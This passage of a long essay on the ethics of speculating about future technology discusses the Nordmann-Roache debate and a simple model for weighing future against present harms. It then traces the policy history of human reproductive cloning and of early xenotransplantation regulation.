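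Nordmann also has an argument that would hold even if ethicists had unlimited time. He doubts that anyone can say what an improved human being would be, since we have no standpoint for judging whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi. Writers on enhancement therefore consider one trait at a time, asking whether a person could be stronger or live longer, much as an engineer might ask about a product. His doubt seems overstated, since people don't need a theory of the ideal human being to judge that a life without dementia would be better. But his argument explains why so much of the literature reads like a list of upgrades.

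### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in the same journal in 2008. According to King and colleagues, she argued that some future possibilities may be very harmful or very good, and that we ought to use ethical analysis to find out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. If ethicists confined themselves to present problems, science would develop without moral guidance and they could only deal with the consequences afterwards.

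Roache added that some of our most important projects began with speculation about solutions. Her examples were embryo selection, which lets parents avoid passing on genetic disorders, and carbon capture as a response to global warming. King and colleagues replied that genetic disorders and global warming were already problems, so a critic of speculation could have approved of both projects. But they conceded that somebody had to imagine the solutions and judge them before they existed, which was most of what Roache wanted the examples to show.

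Antibiotic resistance is a better case for Roache, who treated the loss of all antibiotics as a future problem that we are right to work on now. King and colleagues object that resistance is already killing people, and cite a review of 31 studies in which patients with bloodstream infections were more likely to die if the bacteria resisted methicillin. They are right, but resistance was still a future problem in 1945, when Alexander Fleming warned about it in his Nobel lecture. Penicillin had barely reached the public, and it would have been foolish to tell him to wait until people died. Unlike grey goo, though, resistance was something Fleming could already produce in a laboratory.

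Roache's argument is weaker for very unlikely possibilities. She defended attention to them by citing the lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole and destroy the earth. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs were worried. If any non-zero chance of catastrophe justified a ban, we would also have to ban chemistry, since some new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

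She also imagined a child trapped in a cave. We would send a rescue team even if it would probably fail. King and colleagues change the case to several children in several caves with too few rescuers, and conclude that the team should go where it has the best chance. That is right if every cave holds one child, but if one of them holds thirty, the rescuers may do better to try that cave even at poor odds. The choice therefore depends on both the chance of success and the number of children.

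Roache accepted that some possibilities are too remote to bother with, and Nordmann never proposed a ban on imagining things. He thought improbable scenarios were a good way for people to examine what they value, as long as nobody mistook them for foresight. Schick therefore dismisses Roache's reply, saying she thought Nordmann objected to speculation itself, when his main worry was that ethical analysis makes an imagined future look real. This criticism is a little harsh, because Nordmann does say, in both the abstract and the body of his article, that speculation squanders ethical concern, and Roache was entitled to answer that claim.

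### Thought experiments and forecasts

Much of the later work tries to separate thought experiments from forecasts, which look similar in writing. Philosophers invent cases to find out what a concept means or whether a principle holds. In a well-known example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, who had meant to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning in the bath and watches. If we think the two men equally bad, then perhaps the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. The argument does not depend on how often such things happen. But when someone uses a forecast to justify a policy, the policy may be useless or harmful if the forecast is false.

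*Speculating about technology in ethics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, illustrates the slide from thought experiment to practical advice with "Cognitive Enhancer X", an imaginary pill that is completely safe and removes fatigue. Asking whether surgeons should have to take it can help clarify how far professional duties extend. But it cannot settle what a surgeons' college should say about modafinil, a real drug for wakefulness, which has side effects, works better for some people than for others and may improve one mental capacity at the expense of another. The imaginary pill is useful because it has none of these complications, which a college writing rules for surgeons has to deal with.

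Rueda similarly distinguishes speculative ethics, which starts from a philosopher's "what if", from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with foresight methods such as expert panels and scenarios built with scientists. He prefers anticipatory ethics for policy. He lists half a dozen foresight methods but doesn't report how well any of them has predicted anything, so the case for them rests on the claim that they are more careful.

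In *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* (2014), Racine, Martin and colleagues examined assumptions in writing about healthy people taking stimulants. These concerned what to call the practice, whether the drugs were safe and effective, how many people took them, and whether guidelines were needed. They recommend that writers state such assumptions, check them against research in other fields and take a broader view of the subject. They also distinguish reasoning based on complete unknowns from prediction based on incomplete evidence. They criticize the argument that society should accept enhancement because it is inevitable, since it draws a moral conclusion from a doubtful forecast.

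Schick thinks the trouble comes from using the wrong kind of bioethics. He borrows a distinction between regulatory and prophetic bioethics from Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the Hastings Center. Regulatory bioethics works towards agreement on rules for current or imminent practice, using ideas such as harm, consent and fairness. Prophetic bioethics is more critical, and is concerned with whether a development is good for people and what we want from it. Schick argues that speculation belongs to the prophetic kind, because nobody can write sensible rules without knowing what a technology will cost, how people will use it or what they will want by then.

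Schick's main examples are articles by the philosopher Colin Farrelly and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, the other founder of the Hastings Center. In 2004 Farrelly compared three principles for distributing genes fairly after a "genetic revolution". Schick complains that the discussion is too abstract to guide anyone. For instance, it would matter a great deal whether parents needed in vitro fertilisation or only an injection. In 1974 Gaylin predicted in *Harper's* that hospitals would keep large numbers of brain-dead bodies, which he called "neomorts", on ventilators to supply organs and blood and to serve as subjects for experiments. This did not happen, partly because such bodies are hard to maintain for long. Schick still prefers Gaylin's article, because it makes readers ask themselves how they already feel about taking organs from the dead.

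Schick may be too forgiving here. Gaylin told a popular audience that all this was possible "with the technology already at hand", and most of them presumably took it as a forecast. If we can always reinterpret a failed forecast as a reflection on the present, we can never call a forecast wrong. Gaylin's forecast has also become slightly more accurate since Schick wrote, as American surgeons have tested pig kidneys in brain-dead people on ventilators, in one case for two months.

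Schick also traces the enhancement debate to science fiction. In 2014 he was already using the phrase "science-fictional habits of mind", which Żuradzki and colleagues later applied to the debate. He means that people get so used to an imagined future that they feel obliged to respond to it. He wants bioethicists to read technological promises as they would read science fiction, asking who is telling the story and what it leaves out. He does not want them to stop reading science fiction itself.

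Johnson and Romanis (2023) give the fullest recent defence of speculation in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, a response to funders and universities that want bioethics to have a measurable effect on policy. They say that speculation can clarify a present problem, prepare for later practical work, or be worth doing even if nothing practical follows. Their example of the first use is the artificial placenta, which does not yet exist in a form that could replace pregnancy. Claire Horn, whose work they discuss, imagines it arriving in today's unequal maternity care, with white women choosing whether to use it and Black women pressured into it. This makes an existing injustice vivid, but proving that the injustice exists still requires evidence from actual hospitals.

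Johnson and Romanis's examples of preparation are less convincing. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experience we liked. They say his question "paved the way" for research on whether time spent online makes our lives go well, but they do not show that anyone doing such research got the question from Nozick.

Johnson and Romanis attach conditions to their defence. Writers should distinguish what is currently possible from what is not, explain why they are discussing the latter, and avoid assuming that a technology is bound to come. They should also admit their own values. For example, some philosophers have suggested that an artificial placenta would offer a compromise on abortion, since a woman could end her pregnancy without the fetus dying. Johnson and Romanis point out that this assumes abortion is a problem that needs solving.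 Nordmann could accept nearly all of these conditions, but he would have more trouble with their claim that bioethicists should prepare for technologies that may never arrive. Whether they are right about that depends on how likely the technology is and what resources the preparation requires.

### What an hour is worth

Rueda says that "having a headache today is less worrisome than having an advanced stage of cancer" next year. So a problem does not deserve priority just because it is happening now. But the headache is certain, while the cancer may be a guess. A rough calculation shows how severity and certainty trade off.

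Suppose an ethicist has one hour, and let the good it would do against some present harm count as 1. Let *p* be the probability that a future harm will occur if nobody works on it, and *h* its size compared with the present harm. Let *a* be the advantage of starting early, meaning the share of the future harm that the hour would prevent, divided by the share of the present harm that it would prevent. The hour spent on the future harm is then worth

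*p* × *h* × *a*,

and it is the better use of the time if this comes to more than 1.

The numbers here are illustrative. Four things must happen before the future harm occurs: the technology has to work, regulators have to allow it, many people have to use it, and their use has to do the damage that critics fear. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, *p* is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. Suppose the future harm would be ten times as large as the present one, and an early hour would prevent twice as large a share of it, because a design is easier to change before anyone has built a factory. An hour spent on the future harm would then prevent 1.25 times as much expected harm as an hour spent on the present one.

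| Illustrative case | Value of the future hour (present hour = 1) |
|---|---|
| Four steps at 50%, harm ten times as large, early advantage of 2 | 1.25 |
| The same, with a fifth step at 50% | 0.63 |
| The same as the first, with no early advantage | 0.63 |
| The same as the first, with each step at 40% | 0.51 |
| The same as the first, with each step at 70% | 4.80 |

In this example, a small change, such as adding one more uncertain step or removing the advantage of an early start, would reverse the answer. The probability is especially easy to get wrong because errors in the steps multiply. If one person gives each step a 40% chance and another gives each 70%, they might not think they disagree very much, but the second thinks the harm is about nine times as likely as the first does.

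Forecasters tend to forget steps. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the President's Council on Bioethics in 2003 that most technological changes depend on scores or even hundreds of things all going right, including people's willingness to use the result. But counting steps can also make an outcome seem too unlikely. A hundred independent steps that are each 99% likely still have a 37% chance of all succeeding. If one breakthrough would make several later steps easy, those steps should not all count as independent, and if there are several routes to the same harm, their probabilities add up.

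The size of the harm causes a different problem, because one can imagine a harm of any size. If *h* is a million, even a probability of one in a hundred thousand gives the future hour a value of 20 with the same early advantage, so the hour always goes to whoever tells the most frightening story. The best defence is to examine *a* closely. If nobody knows how the catastrophe would come about, an hour's thought will probably prevent none of it, and *a* will be close to zero. It can even be negative if the hour does damage, and King and colleagues worry that talk of grey goo and posthuman futures may hold back useful research.

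The ethicist could also wait. Suppose that in five years everyone will know whether the technology works, but the advantage of starting early will be gone. If the technology doesn't work, the ethicist can spend the hour on the present harm, which is worth 1. If it does, only three uncertain steps remain and the hour is worth 1.25. Waiting is worth 1.125 on average, so starting now is still better because an early hour is twice as effective. If it were less than 1.8 times as effective, waiting would be better. Waiting makes most sense when regulators can correct a mistake later, as they can by withdrawing a drug. It makes less sense for a change to human embryos, which children may inherit before anyone notices a problem.

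## Human cloning: a ninety-day inquiry and its results

On February 23, 1997, the *Observer* reported that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep from an adult cell. They had put nuclei from a ewe's udder cells into 277 emptied eggs, implanted the 29 embryos that developed, and got one live lamb, Dolly. The next day President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report within ninety days on how the government could prevent abuse of the technique. A week later he forbade federal agencies to spend money on cloning human beings, though a private clinic could still legally try it. No agency was funding such work, and Congress had already barred federal funding for research that created human embryos.

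### What the commission decided

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission took 105 days to complete its inquiry. It held hearings in March and asked philosophers, lawyers, theologians and biologists for papers. Its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), deals only with using the method that produced Dolly to create a child. The commissioners left out research on embryos, which Congress and a federal panel had recently considered.

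The commission's members could not agree on all the ethical issues, but they agreed that trying to clone a child would be too dangerous. The woman who gave the eggs would undergo hormone treatment, the woman who carried the pregnancy would risk repeated miscarriages, and any child might have severe abnormalities. Doctors sometimes take large risks with a new treatment because the patient is already ill, but that justification does not apply to cloning, because the child would not exist before the attempt.

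The commissioners thought the other feared harms might justify a ban later, but that the country needed more time to discuss them. These included "more speculative psychological harms", mainly that a cloned child might feel less of an individual, and effects on social values, such as a new eugenics or a habit of treating children as objects. "Time is an ally", they wrote, because it would bring more data from animals and a fuller national debate.

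Both kinds of harm were speculative, since nobody had yet tried to clone a person, but the commissioners had some evidence about the physical risk and almost none about the psychological one. Waiting would do little to change that. Cloning more lambs would show whether clones were often born deformed, which the commissioners had already answered, but not how a girl feels about growing up as her mother's genetic twin. Ordinary identical twins are some guide, and they mostly seem to cope, but neither has to follow a life that the other has already lived.

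The final chapter, *Recommendations of the Commission*, asked Clinton to continue the funding ban and to request that private clinics and companies comply voluntarily. It asked Congress to outlaw any attempt to create a child by this method, with a sunset clause requiring a review of the ban after three to five years. Before then, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethics. The law should not interfere with cloning animals, DNA or cell lines. If Congress lifted the ban, or never passed one, clinics should offer cloning only after research trials with independent review and informed consent.

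Clinton sent Congress a bill the same day, June 9, that called for a review after five years. In his *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (Clinton 1997), he cited the danger to the child and said that cloning could also threaten "the sacred family bonds" and turn children into objects. The commission had deliberately put off judging those harms, but the president was already using them to argue for the ban.

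### The objection to cautious objections

Some witnesses thought even the safety argument was weaker than it looked. The law lets couples conceive when they know their child may inherit a serious disease, and the philosopher Dan Brock reported the view that cloning should be restricted no more than that. The law professor John Robertson went further, arguing that a cloned girl born with a disability could not complain that her parents should have had her in some safer way, because without cloning she would not exist. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that cloning made her worse off.

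This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. The commissioners answered that nobody can compare existence with non-existence, and that the argument would excuse almost any amount of suffering. The second reply is slightly overstated, since the argument does not excuse creating a life so bad that it is not worth living. Parfit gave a better answer, which was that if the parents could instead have a different child without these burdens, their moral reason to do so is as strong as it would be if the same child could be born without them.

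Robertson also made a more moderate case in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited* (Robertson 2000). He accepted that the present waste of eggs, embryos and fetuses was a valid concern, but thought society should allow some uses of cloning once research had given reasonable assurance that it would produce healthy children. His argument rests on reproductive liberty, the idea that people should be free to decide whether to have children. *Therapeutic cloning and reproductive liberty* gives forced sterilisation and the denial of abortion as the standard violations of this liberty. For a person who produces no eggs or sperm, cloning might be the only way to have a genetically related child.

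A right not to be sterilised does not easily extend to a right to a particular laboratory technique. Someone who cannot clone can still use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt, but loses the genetic link. That link matters a great deal to some people, but the state injures them less by withholding it than by sterilising them. The philosopher Joyce Havstad argued that if liberty is the reason to let people clone, then the clone's liberty to shape her own life counts too. She added that neither the non-identity problem nor the fact that genes are not destiny removes the duty to protect that liberty.

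### Repugnance

Leon Kass had been arguing against cloning since 1967, when he answered a newspaper column by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg about its eugenic advantages. He testified to the commission in March 1997 and published his essay in the *New Republic* a week before the commission reported. In the longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998), he wrote that most people found the prospect of cloning humans revolting but could not say why. He did not think this discredited their reaction. He argued that few of us could fully justify our horror at incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or at eating human flesh, and that we would distrust anyone who tried to talk us out of it. In such cases, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", he wrote.

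Kass granted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people have calmly accepted some things that once disgusted them. But he never quite solved the problem of how to tell wise repugnance from prejudice, which requires ordinary reasons. His own record shows the difficulty. In 1972 he warned that making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. In vitro fertilisation has since become routine, and most people no longer find it repugnant. Kass could reply that people have grown coarser, but then no change in their feelings could count against him.

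Kass's essay does give ordinary arguments against cloning. A clone would start life with "a genotype that has already lived", and everyone would compare her with the original. Choosing a child's whole genetic make-up in advance would make having children more like manufacturing them, and would be a kind of despotism over the child. The commission had deferred these concerns, among others, and Kass thought it could have judged them at once. He complained that bioethicists had turned large human questions into "pretty thin gruel", and that the two witnesses who defended cloning, Robertson and the philosopher Ruth Macklin, were both bioethicists. Wilmut, who had made Dolly, said he would find cloning a person offensive. This case was an exception if bioethicists tend to adopt the hopes of scientists, as Hedgecoe argued about pharmacogenetics.

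Four years later Kass was chairing the President's Council on Bioethics under Bush, and its first report was *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). Every member agreed that cloning to produce children was unsafe and morally unacceptable. Besides safety, they listed five kinds of concern: the child's identity, the manufacture of children, eugenics, confused family relations and the effect on society. The members weighed these concerns differently, so they agreed more on the verdict than on the reasons for it.

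The council also tried to show that the safety objection would still hold in the future. More than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals were failing, and many of the clones born alive were deformed or ill. The members argued that the danger might last, and that nobody could ethically find out, because each experiment meant to make cloning safer would put another child at risk. The figures were a very good reason not to try in 2002, but the claim about the future is less convincing. Some child has to be the first born by any new method, and an argument this strict would also have prevented in vitro fertilisation. If monkeys were regularly born healthy from cloning, the risk to a human child would be much smaller, though never zero.

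The main change between the two reports was in the membership. Biologists had cloned several more species, but no one had learned anything new about the psychology of cloned people, because none existed. The council reached by reflection the conclusion that the commission had wanted more time to consider.

Its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A scientist could in principle make an embryo from a patient's cell, take stem cells from it and grow tissue that the patient's immune system would not reject. Taking the stem cells would destroy the embryo. Ten members, including Kass and Francis Fukuyama, wanted a four-year moratorium. Seven, including Elizabeth Blackburn and Michael Sandel, wanted to let the research go ahead under regulation. The National Academies had backed research cloning that January. They had also recommended a ban on cloning children, which Congress would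 reconsider within five years.

### Why Congress passed no ban

Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning to produce children, and so did large majorities in opinion polls cited in The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, but Congress never passed a ban. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, written by opponents of all human cloning, attributes this to the dispute over embryos.

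The commission had managed to keep embryo research out of its report, but legislators had to specify which act would be a crime. A ban on creating cloned embryos would stop research too. A ban only on putting them into a womb would let researchers create embryos but force them to destroy the embryos or keep them frozen, and opponents called such proposals "clone-and-kill" bills. Both sides could support a ban on cloning children, but many of these opponents preferred no law to the narrower ban, and supporters of the research preferred no law to a complete one.

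The votes fit this account. In July 2001 the House passed a complete ban, sponsored by Dave Weldon, by 265 to 162, but the Senate never voted on it. The House passed the ban again in 2003, and again the Senate did not vote. In 2007 a bill to ban only the cloning of children failed in the House by 204 to 213. Kass had urged Congress to pass the complete ban in *Preventing a Brave New World*, arguing that once laboratories held cloned embryos, the best chance to control the technology would be gone. This is a reasonable worry about enforcement, since a private clinic can move an embryo from a dish to a womb in a few minutes. But because supporters of the complete ban insisted on it, neither ban became law.

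The Food and Drug Administration filled part of the gap in 1998, when it wrote to research review boards that anyone wanting to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. By the mid-2010s, seven states had banned all human cloning and ten more had banned only cloning to produce children. More than half the states had no law on the subject.

Other countries moved faster. More than thirty had banned all forms of human cloning by 2005. Canada's law covers any technique, including ones not yet invented, while American bills mostly described the one used to clone Dolly. Britain explicitly permitted research cloning in 2001. The United Nations planned a treaty, but the same dispute over embryos prevented it. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. Eighty-four countries,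 including the United States and Germany, voted for it, while Britain, India and South Korea voted against it.

Few of the 1997 report's recommendations were adopted. Clinton kept the funding ban he had already imposed, but Congress did not pass the law or its sunset clause. Clinton also wanted a follow-up report after four and a half years, but it never came because Bush had replaced the commission by then. If Congress had passed the bill at once, its five-year review would have fallen in 2002, when the members could have learned nothing new about the harms that the commission had put off considering.

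### Announcements, a fraud and real embryos

In January 1998 a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, announced that he would clone a human being, but he seems to have done nothing toward it. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos then said that they would produce a clone within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) records that in 2002 Antinori claimed three cloned pregnancies, two in Russia and one in an Islamic state, and that Zavos, by then his former partner, disputed the claim. In January 2004 Zavos said that he had implanted a cloned embryo. Two weeks later he said that the pregnancy had failed.

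The oddest claim came from Clonaid, a company set up by the Raëlians, who believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth. After federal inspectors began looking into its laboratory in West Virginia, the company moved abroad, and in December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. By 2004 it claimed fourteen cloned children. A simple comparison of the DNA of mother and child would have settled the matter, but Clonaid never let anyone test the children, so there is little reason to believe its claims.

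Meanwhile, competent laboratories were failing to clone human embryos. In 2001 the company Advanced Cell Technology put new nuclei into nineteen human eggs. Seven began to divide, and none got past six cells. In 2004 Hwang Woo Suk of Seoul National University reported that he had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made eleven more stem cell lines, matched to patients. His university found that he had fabricated both results.

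For almost two years, people on both sides of the embryo debate had argued about an ability that nobody had. But the case did have victims, the women who supplied eggs for Hwang's research. Contrary to what he had published, some were junior scientists in his laboratory, who gave their eggs secretly, and others were paid. Collecting eggs requires hormone injections and minor surgery, with a small risk of serious complications. The old rules about consent and pressure on subordinates, written for existing research, already covered this harm.

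Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon produced real cloned human embryos in 2013, after years of experiments that used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. The team found that adding caffeine to the culture helped. They took stem cells from the embryos and put none of the embryos into a womb. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly. The group made the embryos with cells from a fetus, not an adult, and transferred about 80 of them, which led to six pregnancies and two live births.

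### Why there is no known cloned child

In *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely 2020), the law professor Henry Greely was puzzled that people had kept announcing plans to clone a child when it was impossible, but had stopped now that it was probably possible. He knew of nobody who had tried since 2013, or even said they would. He considered several explanations, but none satisfied him.

Legal bans do not seem to be the main reason that no cloned child has appeared, because none has appeared in the many countries that never banned cloning either. Most of the bans predate the announcements of the early 2000s and did not deter people from making them. The bans may still have kept established clinics in rich countries from trying to clone a child.

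Professional norms probably matter more. Very few people can clone a primate embryo, and those who can have laboratories and reputations to lose. Such norms can fail, as they did when He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies, but he was a single scientist using a technique that many laboratories could use. Cloning requires rarer skills and a good supply of eggs.

Cloning a person would also be dangerous. At the rate the Chinese group achieved, a clinic would need about forty embryos and three pregnancies for each live birth. That is no better than Wilmut's one lamb from 29 embryos, though the species differ and the numbers are tiny. Making forty embryos would take many more than forty eggs, and two of every three pregnant women would lose the pregnancy. A reckless doctor might accept this, but he would have to persuade quite a few women to accept it too. But the danger does not explain why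 the announcements stopped, since it was at least as great when Seed and Antinori were making them.

Demand may never have been large. Kass himself expected in 1997 that cloning would be unpopular at first, because it was expensive and required surgery and surrogates, and because most people would prefer to have children the usual way. Greely doubted that bioethicists had taught the public that a clone is not a copy of a person, though he would have liked to think so. He pointed out that there are still grieving parents and vain billionaires, and that companies sell cloned pets.

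The last explanation is induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary cells, often from skin, that scientists have returned to an embryo-like state. Shinya Yamanaka made them from mouse cells in 2006, and he and James Thomson made them from human cells a year later. They match the patient, and making them doesn't require collecting eggs or destroying embryos, so the main medical reason for cloning human embryos largely disappeared. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely says that scientists "can effectively do the same thing with skin cells" and that the public now finds gene editing more interesting. Landymore (2026) explained that when the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson said in 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", he meant that he had some of these cells.

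These cells removed many laboratories' reason to practise the first half of the procedure, though they are no use to someone who wants a cloned baby. That practice would have made the second half easier for others. Together with the norms and the danger, its loss seems to me the most likely answer to most of Greely's puzzle. Around 2002, the people who wanted to clone a child did not know how. Since 2013 a few people have known how, but they have had little reason to do it and much to lose.

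The commission can therefore take little credit for the absence of cloned children before 2013, because nobody could have made one during that time. A ban might have prevented some failed attempts, which could have injured the women involved. The forecast that human cloning was close was wrong by a wide margin, though it was reasonable in 1997, given that a sheep had been cloned. The forecasts about cloned children's minds and families remain untested. It is just possible that a cloned child exists and that her parents have kept it secret, since she would look like any other child.

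### "Brainless clones"

On March 30, 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published Antonio Regalado's report "Inside the stealthy startup that pitched brainless human clones". The startup, R3 Bio of Richmond, California, had just announced that it was raising money to make monkey "organ sacks", sets of organs without a brain, as an alternative to animal testing. According to Regalado, its founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched growing brainless human clones as spare bodies. An old or sick person might receive organs from a clone or have their brain moved into it.

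R3 Bio denied this. Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* quotes the company's statement that allegations of any intent to create human clones "are categorically false", and that Schloendorn never spoke of surrogates carrying such clones. Yet a co-founder said the team "reserves the right to hold hypothetical futuristic discussions" on the subject. According to Silicon Canals, the magazine also cited a 2023 letter to stakeholders, signed by Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning", and a session he gave in Boston in 2025 called "Full Body Replacement". So there is good evidence that he discussed the idea, but no evidence that the company has tried it, and the magazine found no sign that R3 Bio had cloned anything larger than a rodent.

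The company later posted a notice on its website that called the coverage sensational and said that R3 Bio works with "microscopic structures in cell culture". Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) reprinted the notice and pointed out that it does not say whether the coverage was accurate.

The arguments of 1997 apply poorly to this proposal. A body without a working brain cannot feel overshadowed by the person it was copied from, so the psychological harms that the commission deferred would not arise. The safety argument also becomes strange, and Jose Cibelli, who took part in the early attempts to clone human embryos, asked what safety could mean "when you're trying to create an abnormal human". The commission had remarked in passing that criminal law already forbade creating people for their organs and discarding the remains, but a promoter of brainless bodies would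 say that they are not people. Kass came closer to the proposal when he included, in his list of things that repelled people in 1997, keeping genetic duplicates of oneself in case one needed tissue or organs.

California bans cloning to produce children, and its law might well cover such a body, but there is still no federal statute. No artificial womb exists that could grow one. Cibelli, whom Tangermann quotes, pointed out that somebody would therefore need to persuade a woman to go through a pregnancy knowing that the fetus would not be normal. She would take the risks of pregnancy for a body that was never meant to be a child.

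## Xenotransplantation: rules written before the transplants

Between 400 and 500 people in Britain die each year while waiting for an organ, according to ISOU (2025), a steering group on the use of donated organs. Pigs could in principle supply all the hearts and kidneys that patients need. But an animal organ might carry a virus that spreads to people who had nothing to do with the transplant, whereas a failed attempt at cloning would have hurt only the child and the women who took part. Ethicists and regulators wrote most of the rules for this risk in the 1990s, long before surgeons had a pig organ that could keep a patient alive for more than a few hours.

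### One patient's benefit, other people's risk

In most medical research, the person who agrees to the experiment also takes the risk. Thom, Ayres and Cooper (2023), in *Update on the ethical, legal, and technical challenges of translating xenotransplantation*, describe xenotransplantation as a balance between a private benefit and a public risk. A man dying of heart failure can reasonably accept a pig's heart that will probably fail, but he cannot accept an infection on behalf of his wife, his nurses or strangers. The drugs that stop his body rejecting the heart also weaken its defences against any virus that comes with it. Animal viruses have crossed to people even without transplants. HIV, for example, descends from a chimpanzee virus.

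The obvious precaution is to test the patient regularly for the rest of his life, but this conflicts with one of the oldest rules of research, that a subject may leave at any time. Researchers lose some data when someone leaves a drug trial, but if someone with a pig kidney stops coming to the hospital, doctors may miss the chance to catch a new disease while only one person has it. Removing the kidney does not solve the problem, because the patient has already been exposed. He can therefore refuse the operation until it begins, but once he has had it, he has given up part of the usual right to withdraw.

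It is unclear how anyone could enforce this. Many countries let officials isolate a person who has a dangerous infection, but a patient who feels well and skips a blood test may not have one. Requiring the family's consent to the transplant would let a relative veto an operation that might save the patient's life, but operating without it would expose the family to a risk they never agreed to. Neither policy would protect strangers whom the patient might infect.

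### From Baby Fae to the British reports

Doctors tried transplanting animal tissue into people long before anyone worried that it might cause epidemics. In 1893 a Bristol physician had three pieces of sheep's pancreas, each about the size of a Brazil nut, put under the skin of a 15-year-old with diabetes, who died three days later. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* (Cheng, 2015) describes this case and a similar attempt in Glasgow ten years later with a cat's pancreas.

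In October 1984 Leonard Bailey, a surgeon at Loma Linda in California, transplanted a baboon's heart into a newborn girl whom the press called Baby Fae. The left side of her own heart was too small to keep her alive, and human hearts of the right size were almost impossible to get. She died 20 days later. Critics asked whether her parents had understood how poor her chances were and whether Bailey had looked hard enough for a human heart, and others objected to killing the baboon. The debate was mostly about the patient and the animal until the following decade, when the danger to other people became a large part of it.

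By then researchers had turned from apes and monkeys to pigs, which breed quickly, have large litters and grow organs of about the right size. The human immune system destroys an ordinary pig organ within minutes or hours, mainly by attacking a sugar on the surface of its cells. Doctors call this hyperacute rejection. In the early 1990s Imutran, a company in Cambridge, produced a pig called Astrid that carried a human gene meant to prevent it. Imutran then put hearts from pigs with this gene into ten monkeys, two of which survived for more than 60 days. In September 1995 the company said it expected to begin transplants into patients in 1996.

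The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, had already set up a working party under the political scientist Albert Weale. Its report, *Animal-to-Human Transplants* (1996), concluded that breeding pigs for their organs was ethically acceptable. But it also found that nobody had dealt adequately with the risk of infection, so it would be unethical to start trials until a new national committee had examined the risk and approved them. Cheng cites the view that this was the first attempt to apply the precautionary principle outside environmental policy. The principle allows regulators to act against a serious risk before they have proof of it.

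To address the problem of withdrawal, the working party proposed that consent to the operation should also count as consent to later monitoring, provided someone explained this to the patient beforehand. An independent body would keep a register of every recipient. Professionals from outside the transplant team would ask for consent, and the first patients would be adults who could decide for themselves. Patients would keep the same claim to a human organ whether they accepted or refused an animal one.

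The government had meanwhile appointed its own committee under the lawyer Ian Kennedy, who was also a member of the Nuffield Council. The committee's report, dated 1996, made similar proposals. In 1997 ministers created the United Kingdom Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority, or UKXIRA, to advise them on whether a proposed trial was safe, likely to work and acceptable in its treatment of animals.

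### The pig retrovirus

The working party had expected breeders to keep dangerous organisms out of the herd. In March 1997 Clive Patience, Robin Weiss and a colleague showed that retroviruses carried in pig DNA could infect human cells in a laboratory dish. A retrovirus copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. If it does this in an egg or sperm cell, the animal's descendants inherit the virus. Every pig carries retroviruses inherited this way, so breeders cannot remove them by keeping the herd in clean housing.

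Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed the result, and the agency suspended trials for five months while investigators rewrote their consent forms and arranged to test pigs and patients. Transplants of pig cells had begun before the rules were written. Between 1990 and 1993, the Swedish surgeon Carl-Gustav Groth put insulin-producing cells from pig fetuses into ten people with diabetes.

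Fritz Bach, a Harvard transplant immunologist who worked on xenotransplantation, thought the FDA's changes missed the main question. In February 1998 he and eight co-authors called in *Nature Medicine* for a moratorium on trials until the public had taken part in deciding whether to run the risk. Bach and a colleague later argued that scientists must ask a community before imposing a risk on it, just as a doctor must ask a patient.

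This is a good argument for asking the public, but "consent" is not quite the right word for the result. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a citizen who objects in a national consultation can be overruled by the majority, and a virus could reach people in countries that held no consultation. Bach wanted something closer to democratic authorisation, which we accept for many other risks, though usually through a less formal process.

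David Sachs, another Harvard immunologist, replied with colleagues that local ethics boards and the FDA could judge the risk. They called xenotransplantation the "most promising, near-term solution" to the shortage of organs and warned that people would die if it were delayed. That warning depended on their forecast that xenotransplantation would work soon, which turned out to be wrong. Nobody had a pig organ that worked for long in a person, so a pause of a few years in 1998 would have caused few deaths, if any, though Sachs could not have known this for certain.

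The FDA refused a moratorium and went on judging each trial separately, as UKXIRA did. Elsewhere Bach had more success. In 1999 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly voted unanimously to recommend a legally binding moratorium, but in 2003 the council's ministers instead adopted rules that let member states allow trials. Canada consulted its citizens and then halted trials in practice without passing a ban. Prompted by a proposed trial of pig cells for diabetes, Australia's medical research council held an inquiry and imposed a five-year halt. Switzerland, where Imutran's new owner had its headquarters, chose a permit system.

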